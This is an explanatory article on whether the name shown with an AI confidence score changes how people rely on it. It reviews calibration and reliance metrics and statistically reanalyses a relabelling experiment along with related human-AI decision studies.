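# Does the name shown with an AI confidence score change how people use it?

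## What a displayed confidence score consists of and how its use is measured

A confidence score is a number that an AI system displays beside an output to indicate how much the user should believe it. Such scores are useful when users cannot easily spot the system's mistakes, for instance when a program suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or describes a photograph to a blind person. The number always appears with a label chosen by the screen's designer, such as "confidence" or "accuracy of the description". Testing whether the choice of label changes what people do requires a way to describe the display and a way to measure the behaviour.

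### The parts of the display

A simple screen might show a question about a photograph and an AI's answer, with the line "AI confidence: 70%" below it. The user cannot see the photograph and has two buttons, accept and reject. A designer can change four things about this display independently.

| Part | On this screen | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 70 out of 100 | 40, or 90 |
| Score name | "AI confidence" | "Accuracy of the description" |
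| Wording of the figure | A percentage, stated as success | "7 in 10"; "fairly likely"; "30% chance of error" |
| Label on the system | None | A banner warning that the assistant makes mistakes |

A 70% chance of success can also be displayed as "30% chance of error." The printed number is different, but it conveys the same value to anyone who knows that the two chances add up to 100%.

On real screens, the name shown with a score can be a long phrase. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) built a screen for people judging answers from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one case, the AI had called a crowded surface "empty", and the screen read "AI Confidence that the explanation accurately describes the image details: 50%". To produce this score, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answered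 them. The score was the share of yes answers, not the answering model's own probability for its answer. Because the value and the name are separate on the screen, He and colleagues could also run a relabelling experiment, which changes the score name but keeps the displayed numbers fixed.

### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In the paper's tests, a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a much smaller 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

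The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *n* answers into *M* bins by score. In each bin they compare the share of right answers (acc) with the mean score (conf), and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

He and colleagues report discriminability alongside ECE. Discriminability is the mean confidence score of the right answers minus the mean score of the wrong ones.

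In an invented example, a system gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. It scores five of them at 90%, and four of those are right. It scores the other five at 50%, and two of those are right. Accuracy is therefore 80% in the upper bin and 40% in the lower bin. In both bins the score is 0.10 higher than the accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10. The mean score is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.77 for the right answers and (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.60 for the wrong ones. The difference between these means, the discriminability, is 0.17.

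| Scores on the same ten answers | ECE | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 50% on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 80% and 40% on the same two groups | 0 | 0.17 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 |
| 90% on the six right answers, 50% on the four wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Subtracting ten points from every score fixes the calibration completely but doesn't change discriminability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also uses the example of the flat 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which of the ten answers to accept. The scores in the last row are badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could accept answers scored 90%, reject those scored 50%, and make no mistakes.

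A nearly flat score has also occurred in real data. He and colleagues tested a score for "informativeness", meaning whether an explanation adds anything beyond restating the question and answer, on one model's answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. Its ECE was 0.152, not much worse than the 0.136 of their own score, which measures how well an explanation rules out the other choices. But its discriminability was 0.000, compared with 0.283 for their score. The informativeness score had a low ECE because it was high for every explanation and the model was right on 84.8% of the questions. A constant score of 100% would have had exactly the same ECE.

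Many studies report a related measure of separation called AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with 0.5 equal to chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps its AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The invented 80% and 40% scores have an AUROC of 0.71 if ties count as half a win. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated system with the same AUROC and a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its right answers to get errors down to 5%. Most of the published values they surveyed for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Calibrated scores that separate poorly are therefore fairly common, and a person who follows one faithfully will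 still accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance means acting on an AI's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as behaviour, separate from any feeling or attitude. On the accept-or-reject screen, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and the false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer, and the false reject rate is the share of right answers that people reject.

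The user study by He and colleagues supplies real counts. For each version of the screen they collected 300 judgements on 100 questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly, and participants could also choose "unsure". One group saw the answer and an explanation without any score. Another also saw a score that the researchers had drawn at random, so that it carried no information. The published percentages imply these counts:

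| | No score: AI right | No score: AI wrong | Random score: AI right | Random score: AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 118 | 91 | 104 | 76 |
| Rejected | 21 | 44 | 27 | 50 |
| Unsure | 11 | 15 | 19 | 24 |

Without a score, people accepted 91 of 150 wrong answers, a false accept rate of 60.7%, and rejected 21 of 150 right ones, a false reject rate of 14.0%. With the random score, the rates were 50.7% and 18.0%. Accuracy was nearly the same when unsure responses were left out. People judged 162 of 274 answers correctly without a score (59.1%) and 154 of 257 with the random score (59.9%).

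The reason is that people accepted fewer answers of both kinds. Each wrong answer they no longer accepted helped their accuracy and each right answer they no longer accepted hurt it, and with equal numbers of right and wrong answers the two nearly cancelled. (The counts illustrate the arithmetic better than they establish an effect of random scores. A ten-point gap with 150 judgements on each side would come up by chance about one time in twelve, and probably more often given that each participant judged ten answers.)

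Gains and losses in accuracy cancel out only if the AI is right and wrong equally often. If it were right nine times in ten and people became ten percentage points more likely to reject any answer, they would reject nine more right answers and one more wrong answer in every hundred. The same change in behaviour would then show up as a large loss of accuracy. Accuracy is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

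The two error rates also have a weakness, because they judge each decision in hindsight. If a score of "AI confidence: 70%" is calibrated, the user knows nothing else about the answer, and both errors are equally bad, then the best policy is to accept every such answer. Yet three in ten of those acceptances will count as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition on similar grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own, and they call it excessive only if it exceeds the rate of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

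Their definition also distinguishes reliance from agreement, since someone who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, see the advice, and then revise. The participants who judged answers about pictures they could not see had little basis for forming their own view, so counting acceptances measures reliance more accurately there than in most tasks. It would be a much poorer measure in a long chat, where a reply can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and the chatbot's influence can build up over many turns without any single moment of acceptance.

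### Stated trust

An easier method is to ask people how much they trust the system, but their answers match their behaviour only loosely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot and were given the correct answer after each one. For 37 of the students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. These students still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. The design explains part of the 61%, because the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and chance switching alone would have produced a figure of around 40%. Still, the ratings alone would have suggested far less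 reliance than the students showed.

Ratings give some information about how people use a system. Students whose chatbot had been right in the first four conversations rated it 4.1 and adopted its answer 95% of the time, so the two measures at least moved in the same direction. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the system and following its recommendations, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. A new score name could therefore raise people's ratings without changing their decisions, or change their decisions without changing their ratings.

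Logs of real conversations record what users did but not what they privately believed. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from chatbots and found that about 71% carried on without visibly checking or challenging the answer.

### Framing, and two expectations about score names

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording alone, while the facts stay the same. In the best-known example, from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated it more favourably as "75% lean", but the gap shrank when they tasted the beef. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which informative experience of the product reduces the label's influence.

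A user who cannot see the photograph is roughly like a shopper who has not tasted the beef, which is some reason to expect that wording on the screen could matter. The comparison is limited because "confidence" and "accuracy" both sound favourable, unlike "lean" and "fat", and because the beef labels changed the printed number as well as the word.

One possibility is that people read only the number, taking 70% as fairly good and 40% as fairly bad, so any favourable name produces the same decisions. Another is that they use the name to work out what the number measures. "Confidence that the answer is correct: 70%" bears directly on whether to accept the answer. People should give less weight to "Accuracy of the description: 70%", because a faithful description can accompany a wrong answer. They would then accept somewhat fewer answers with high scores and somewhat more with low ones, so the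 overall acceptance rate could stay level even though the response to each score changed.

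## How large a label effect the experiment could have missed

He and colleagues concluded from their relabelling experiment that behaviour follows "the numeric signal's distribution rather than its label". They tested three scores under different names. The fidelity score is the share of yes answers that GPT-4o gives to questions checking an explanation against the picture. The contrastiveness score measures how well the explanation rules out the other answer choices, and the product score multiplies the two. For each score, one group of people saw a generic name and at least one other group saw a name that described fidelity or contrastiveness. Their evidence is a null result. When the same scores appeared under different names, people's accuracy and false accept rates were similar, and most of the differences fell within the error bars. The names may make no real difference, or they may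 make one that the experiment was too small to detect. A non-significant p-value doesn't show which is true, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

Researchers often overlook the possibility that a study missed a real effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% said the study might have missed a real one. They also counted softer wording such as "the groups were similar" as a misreading. He and colleagues use this kind of wording when they write "nearly identical outcomes".

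### The interval around a difference

He et al. publish a rate and an error margin for each condition, but no intervals for the differences between conditions. The intervals, counts and power figures below are new calculations from their published tables.

The largest accuracy gap between two names came from the contrastiveness score. Under the name "AI Confidence that the explanation rules out the other choices", people judged 175 of 273 answers correctly (64.1%). Under the generic name, "AI Confidence that the explanation is correct", they judged 190 of 275 correctly (69.1%). These counts leave out "unsure" responses. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* judgements is

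$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 2.9 points for the first rate and 2.8 for the second. Both match the published margins, so the ± figures for accuracy are single standard errors, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.8²) = 4.0 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of about ±8. The 5-point gap is compatible with anything from the generic name lowering accuracy by 3 points to raising it by 13.

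The other comparisons are about as imprecise. (The differences come from the counts, so one of them is 0.1 away from the difference between the rounded rates.)

| Score shown | Specific name | Accuracy, generic name | Accuracy, specific name | Generic minus specific | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fidelity | 61.3% | 62.9% | −1.7 | −9.7 to +6.4 |
| Contrastiveness | Contrastiveness | 69.1% | 64.1% | +5.0 | −2.9 to +12.9 |
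| Product of the two | Fidelity | 70.2% | 67.5% | +2.7 | −5.0 to +10.5 |
| Product of the two | Contrastiveness | 70.2% | 68.5% | +1.7 | −6.0 to +9.5 |

All four intervals include zero, but they also include differences that a designer would care about. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends likelihood ratios for weighing "no effect" against a specific alternative. For the contrastiveness score, a true difference of 10 points fits the data as well as no difference, because the observed gap of 5 points is midway between the two.

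Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The *Statistical primer* on sample size gives a standard formula for the number of observations needed in each group to compare two proportions:

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p̄ is the average of the two proportions, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 64% to 75% takes 274 judgements per condition, almost exactly the number He and colleagues had, so their experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Showing the product score raised accuracy by 11.1 points compared with showing no score. The experiment could therefore be expected to detect an effect of changing the name only if that effect was about as large as the effect of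 showing the score. If the true effect were 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in four, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,400 judgements per condition.

Some studies report the smallest effect they could detect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice about vehicle listings, in which 60 people per condition made 16 judgements each. It reports that the experiment could detect a difference of 5.93 points between two conditions at 80% power, and its results chart shades the effects that were too small to detect.

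### Ten answers from each person

The calculations so far treat the 300 judgements in a condition as though 300 people had made them. In fact 30 people made ten each. If some people are generally better at the task, ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people, and ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

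$$\mathrm{DE}=1+\rho(m-1)$$

where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. Suppose ρ is 0.1. With ten answers each, the design effect is 1.9, and 300 judgements are worth about 158 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38. The interval for the contrastiveness score widens to between −6 and +16 points, and the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect rises from 11 points to more than 15.

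The right value of ρ is uncertain. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of clinicians, allowed for values between 0.1 and 0.4 in its planning. But some studies that measured how much people differed in accuracy found almost no difference. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, the participant's identity explained none of the variance in diagnostic accuracy, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports participant-level variance of practically zero.

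There is a reason to expect a low value for accuracy in the relabelling experiment too. Each participant saw five right and five wrong answers, so differences in how trusting people are mostly cancel out, as the lower acceptance under the random score did. (They do not cancel in the false accept and false reject rates, where a trusting person can account for five false accepts alone.)

Every condition also used the same 100 questions. A question that is hard under one name is probably hard under another, so some of the noise cancels out when conditions are compared. If the questions varied in difficulty as much as the vehicle listings did, using the same ones would narrow the intervals by roughly a tenth. The true margin on an accuracy difference is then plausibly between ±7 and ±11 points, and calculating it more precisely would require the individual responses.

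### False rejects of the product score

One difference between names, in the false reject rate, came closer to significance than any of the accuracy gaps. The rate was 8.7% when the product score had the generic name and 16.0% when it had the fidelity name, "AI Confidence that the explanation accurately describes the image details".

He and colleagues say that they removed unsure responses before calculating their measures. That is true of accuracy, but the two error rates fit only if unsure responses stayed in the denominators, which are all 150 right answers for false rejects and all 150 wrong answers for false accepts. Under the generic name, 8.7% of 150 is 13 false rejects and 45.3% of 150 is 68 false accepts, which makes 81 errors. Participants gave 272 definite judgements, so 191 were correct, and 191/272 is the published accuracy of 70.2%. The same arithmetic works for the other names,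 except that the published false accept rate of 44.4% under the fidelity name matches no whole number out of 150. The rest of that row implies 66, or 44.0%.

The published margins are a bigger problem. They are ±1.2 points for the 8.7% and ±1.6 for the 16.0%, but the standard errors for 13 and 24 out of 150 are 2.3 and 3.0. The published figures are the standard errors for 13 and 24 out of all 300 judgements, which are rates half as large. With those margins, the 7.3-point difference would be almost four standard errors, with a p-value below 0.001. With the correct standard errors, it is 1.9 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.08.

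Both p-values assume independent judgements. Each person judged five right answers, so a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements would give a design effect of 1.4 and raise the first p-value to about 0.10. The experiment also contains five pairs of conditions that show the same score under different names, and a simple correction for five tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The pattern doesn't hold for every score, since the fidelity score produced slightly fewer false rejects under its own name (10.0%) than under the generic one (12.0%).

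Recovering the full counts for the product score shows where the extra rejections came from.

| Name on the product score | Right: accepted | Right: rejected | Right: unsure | Wrong: accepted | Wrong: rejected | Wrong: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 122 | 13 | 15 | 68 | 69 | 13 |
| Fidelity | 116 | 24 | 10 | 66 | 71 | 13 |
| Contrastiveness | 127 | 20 | 3 | 67 | 62 | 21 |

People rejected 11 more right answers under the fidelity name than under the generic name but accepted only 6 fewer, because there were 5 fewer "unsure" responses. Under the contrastiveness name, they rejected 7 more right answers and also accepted 5 more, because hardly anyone was unsure about a right answer. Part of the apparent increase in distrust may be a greater willingness to accept or reject an answer instead of responding "unsure", though these counts are too small to support much of a conclusion.

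The difference could still matter if it is real. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, people would lose between six and seven more right answers in every hundred. The chart of the relabelling results by He and colleagues shows only accuracy and false accepts. Between the generic and fidelity names, false accepts fell from 68 to 66 and accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so readers can't tell from the chart that false rejects nearly doubled.

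### The link between calibration error and accuracy

He and colleagues also argue that the numbers matter. They showed four scores under the same generic name and compared each score's ECE with how accurately people judged the AI's answers. They report that ECE explained about 60% of the variance in user accuracy and in false accepts. The last column below shows user accuracy when two of the scores appeared under their own names.

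| Score | ECE on the 100 questions | Accuracy, generic name | False accepts, generic name | Accuracy, own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.133 | 70.2% | 45.3% | – |
| Average of fidelity and contrastiveness | 0.227 | 66.2% | 52.7% | – |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| Fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 62.9% |

Recalculating from the table gives 59% for accuracy, as reported, but 77% for false accepts, which is higher than reported. Both figures are based on four data points. The correlation between ECE and accuracy is −0.77, and with four unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that strong would occur about 23% of the time. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.99 to +0.74, so the data don't even establish that better calibration goes with better judgements.

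If names make no difference, the accuracies measured for the contrastiveness and fidelity scores under their own names should serve as well as those measured under the generic name. Using them instead raises the explained variance from 59% to 96%. A statistic that changes this much when two of its four points are remeasured is weak evidence. It also doesn't single out calibration, because discriminability, which He and colleagues measured on the full set of 500 questions, explains 76% of the variance in the original four accuracies. People may have done better with the product score because it separated right answers from wrong ones more widely.

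### Testing whether the names are equivalent

To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points. They then test two hypotheses, one that the true difference is at least 3 points in one direction and one that it is at least that large in the other. If the data reject both, the true difference is probably smaller than 3 points. The data reject both when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±3 points. Drug regulators use the same rule when they count a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the ratio of the two lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25.

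He and colleagues did not set a margin, and one chosen after seeing the results could too easily be picked to suit them. To pass on accuracy, the comparisons would have needed margins of ±8.4 points for the fidelity score, ±11.6 for the contrastiveness score, and ±9.2 and ±8.2 for the product score under its two specific names. The margin for the contrastiveness score is wider than the entire benefit of showing the product score.

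Averaging the comparisons across the three scores gives a more useful limit. On average, accuracy was 1.9 points higher under the generic name, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +6.2. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers widens the interval to −4 to +8. An average effect of 10 points is very unlikely, so the data support the claim that these names have no large effect on accuracy. A moderate effect is still possible, and an average can hide effects that differ between scores.

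Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the sample that a stricter test would need, assuming that the true difference is zero:

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.282. Δ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of a single judgement, which is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458 at 70% accuracy. A margin of 3 points, about a quarter of the benefit of showing the product score, gives Δ = 0.03/0.458 = 0.0655 and requires about 4,000 judgements per condition. If each person makes ten judgements, the experiment would need 400 people under each name instead of 30, or 760 if the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1.

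An online study of this size is affordable, at roughly $2,500 for two names with 400 people each. This estimate assumes about $3 a person, based on the main study by He and colleagues, who spent $1,561 on participants for 17 conditions of 30 people. If half the AI's answers were right, each condition would also include about 2,000 judgements of right answers, enough to test false rejects against the same 3-point margin if people reject about 12% of right answers, again before allowing for clustering.

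## How people respond to the number itself

He and colleagues argued that people's behaviour follows the displayed number and ignores the score's name. Their evidence for the first claim, which comes from four scores shown under the same name, is thin. Other researchers have varied the displayed values while keeping the wording the same, which better shows how closely people follow a number and what happens when it is wrong. A useful benchmark is a user who makes the best possible use of the score.

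### Combining a score with one's own evidence

Suppose an AI's answer has a calibrated score of 80%, and the user half-remembers a fact that counts against it. A chance of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Suppose also that the user's evidence is 3 to 2 against, meaning that the user would be one and a half times as likely to have it if the answer were wrong as if it were right. The ideal user multiplies the two: 4/1 × 2/3 = 8/3, or odds of 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or 73%. In general, for a score *s*,

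$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times L$$

where *P* is the probability that the answer is right and *L* is how likely the evidence would be if the answer were right, divided by how likely it would be if the answer were wrong.

| Score | Probability with evidence 3 to 2 against | Probability with evidence 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 73% | 31% |
| 95% | 93% | 68% |

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the ideal user accepts any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right after combining the score with other evidence. Evidence that favors 3 to 2 for or against the answer can therefore change the decision only when the score is between 40% and 60%, while 9-to-1 evidence can change it for any score between 10% and 90%.

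A much simpler rule is to accept every answer with a score above a fixed cut-off, such as 50%, and ignore everything else. This rule leads to almost the same decisions as the full calculation for someone with weak evidence, such as a person who cannot see the photograph the AI is describing. It leads to much worse decisions for an expert with strong evidence.

The multiplication also assumes that the user's evidence and the AI's score are independent, given whether the answer is right. If the user and the AI relied on the same misleading article, multiplying would count that article twice.

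### How far decisions follow the score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw a line saying the model was "correct N times out of 10" on similar people, which gave the score without calling it "confidence".

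People who saw no score chose the AI's prediction about equally often whether the model was sure or unsure. People who saw the score chose it considerably more often when the score was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, and below 60% it may have made people slightly less willing to follow the AI. This pattern looks more like people using a cut-off than multiplying odds, but we can't tell which rule each person used from an average over people with different habits.

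The score didn't make final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The score could have helped only people who could also tell which of their own guesses were more likely to be right. In a yes-or-no task, one side must be right whenever the two disagree. The AI was more accurate than people at every score level, so it was also right in most of the disagreements at every level. Someone who knew only the score and their own first guess would therefore have done best by always following the AI, whatever the score.

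In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people judge which university students were likely to drop out. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's accepted more of its wrong answers than those who didn't, even though committing first might be expected to make people weigh their own evidence more.

The score also seems to matter when people can see good evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, reprinted as a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people each judged eight fact-checks by an AI. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and most did. Participants still used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its "certainty" was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. They were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain,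 by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. It made no reliable difference to their reliance or confidence whether they read an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither.

This comparison has a weakness, because the high and low scores belonged to different claims. A claim that received a low score may have made people uncertain even without the number. Not every study finds that people follow the score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which examined people answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation changed how much the score mattered.

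### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

A user who works with a system for a while also sees how often it is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from a model. They varied three things:

- the confidence scores on individual predictions, which were all between 50% and 80% for some people and all between 80% and 100% for others;
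- the accuracy that the researchers stated for the model, 60% or 90%;
- the accuracy that participants learned the model had achieved on their first 20 cases, 55% or 95%.

Higher confidence scores changed people's belief in the model's predictions much more than how often they switched to them. Among participants whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, high scores added 7.2 percentage points to the average belief that a prediction was correct. According to Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement, the level of the scores accounted for about 11% of the variation between people in belief, but only 0.5% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's prediction.

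In the next 20 cases, everyone saw the same predictions, 16 of which were right. People who had seen the model get 95% right switched to its predictions more often than people who had seen it get 55% right, by 0.75 standard deviations. A higher stated accuracy raised switching by 0.19 standard deviations. The confidence scores had no detectable effect on switching, though they still affected belief.

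Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people follow a prediction only if their belief in it passes a threshold. If so, a 7-point rise in belief would change the decision only for people who were within 7 points of the threshold. This would reconcile their result with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants each saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare strong predictions with weak ones. No participant in the speed-dating study saw both ranges.

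Participants' own first predictions were right only 54% of the time in the first phase, so their evidence was very weak. An ideal user in their position who took the scores at face value would have switched to the model at almost any score in either range. It is therefore less surprising that the level of the scores made almost no difference to participants' behaviour.

Reliance on observed accuracy is harder to judge. Getting 11 of 20 cases right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 32% and 77%, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn that relying on so few cases may be irrational. But 11 out of 20 is good evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%, and people who see scores above 80% on a model that is right about half the time have good reason to discount them.

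They also suggest that people may regard "accuracy" as a fact and "confidence" as only an estimate. The experiment can't test this because the two numbers differed in more than name. The accuracy figure described the whole model, while the confidence score described one prediction.

### Why the name might not matter

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe how a person reads a score with two quantities:

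$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *s* is the displayed score and *v* is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers *v* across all scores, and sensitivity, *w*, determines how much *v* changes with *s*. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Li and Steyvers estimated that people who had not yet had any feedback started, on average, with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. A person with those values would read a score of 50% as 65% and a score of 20% as 41%. Sensitivity varied widely between individuals.

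In this model, a score's name can affect behaviour only by changing *b* or *w*. If people look only at the number, both stay the same whatever the name, so the name has no effect. But a name that does have an effect could also seem to have none, for example if calling the score "accuracy of the description" halved people's sensitivity.

| Displayed score | Reading with *w* = 0.69 | Reading with *w* = 0.345 |
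|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 70% | 77% | 71% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | 41% | 53% |

A person who accepts anything that seems more likely right than wrong would accept the answers scored 90% and 70% under either name. Only answers with low scores would change from rejected to accepted. If an experiment recorded acceptances and used mostly high scores, people would accept almost the same number of answers under both names, even though the name had changed what they believed about every answer. Asking people for a probability after each answer, as Rechkemmer and Yin did, would reveal the change.

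Studies that keep the name constant can't measure its effect, so a strong response to the number in these studies doesn't show that the name has no effect. They can show how little protection people have against inflated scores if they attend mainly to the number. If a designer gave an inflated score a more modest name, users who read only the number would accept the same wrong answers as before.

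### Badly calibrated scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to inflated and deflated confidence scores. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each score was within 15 points of its group's average.

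| Average score | Advice adopted | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

The researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". The published rates are best used for comparing groups. They can't be false accept and false reject rates for the same advice as the 57% adoption rate, because people who followed 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice would have followed no more than 28% overall.

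People adopted the AI's answers roughly as if they were applying a fixed confidence cut-off, though the effect was weaker. If the scores were spread evenly, someone who accepted everything above 70% would accept one in six answers from the underconfident AI, half from the calibrated one and five in six from the overconfident one. When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of the underconfident AI's users and 26% of the overconfident AI's users described its confidence correctly, and most thought it was appropriate. Trust ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups.

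In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a larger contrast. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from an AI that was right on ten of them. The advice came with a verbal statement of high, moderate or slight confidence. Participants answered alone and could then revise. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". In the miscalibrated cases, people who had started with a wrong answer were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept it (odds ratio 6.29, compared with 0.54 in the calibrated cases).

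These results show how strongly people follow the displayed level, but they don't measure the benefit of calibrating a system. Fregosi and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. But even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in five of the answers it scores at 80%, and the study would have counted those errors as miscalibrated if they were shown with high confidence. By this definition, anyone who simply follows the level will do well on the calibrated answers and badly on the others. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with each puzzle tied to one kind of advice, so some of the gap could come from differences between the puzzles.

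Good calibration may also not be enough if people misread probabilities. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) drew on prospect theory, which holds that people making choices under risk treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. On the curve they used, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore adjusted calibrated forecasts in the opposite direction, so that a forecast of about 79% would appear as 90%.

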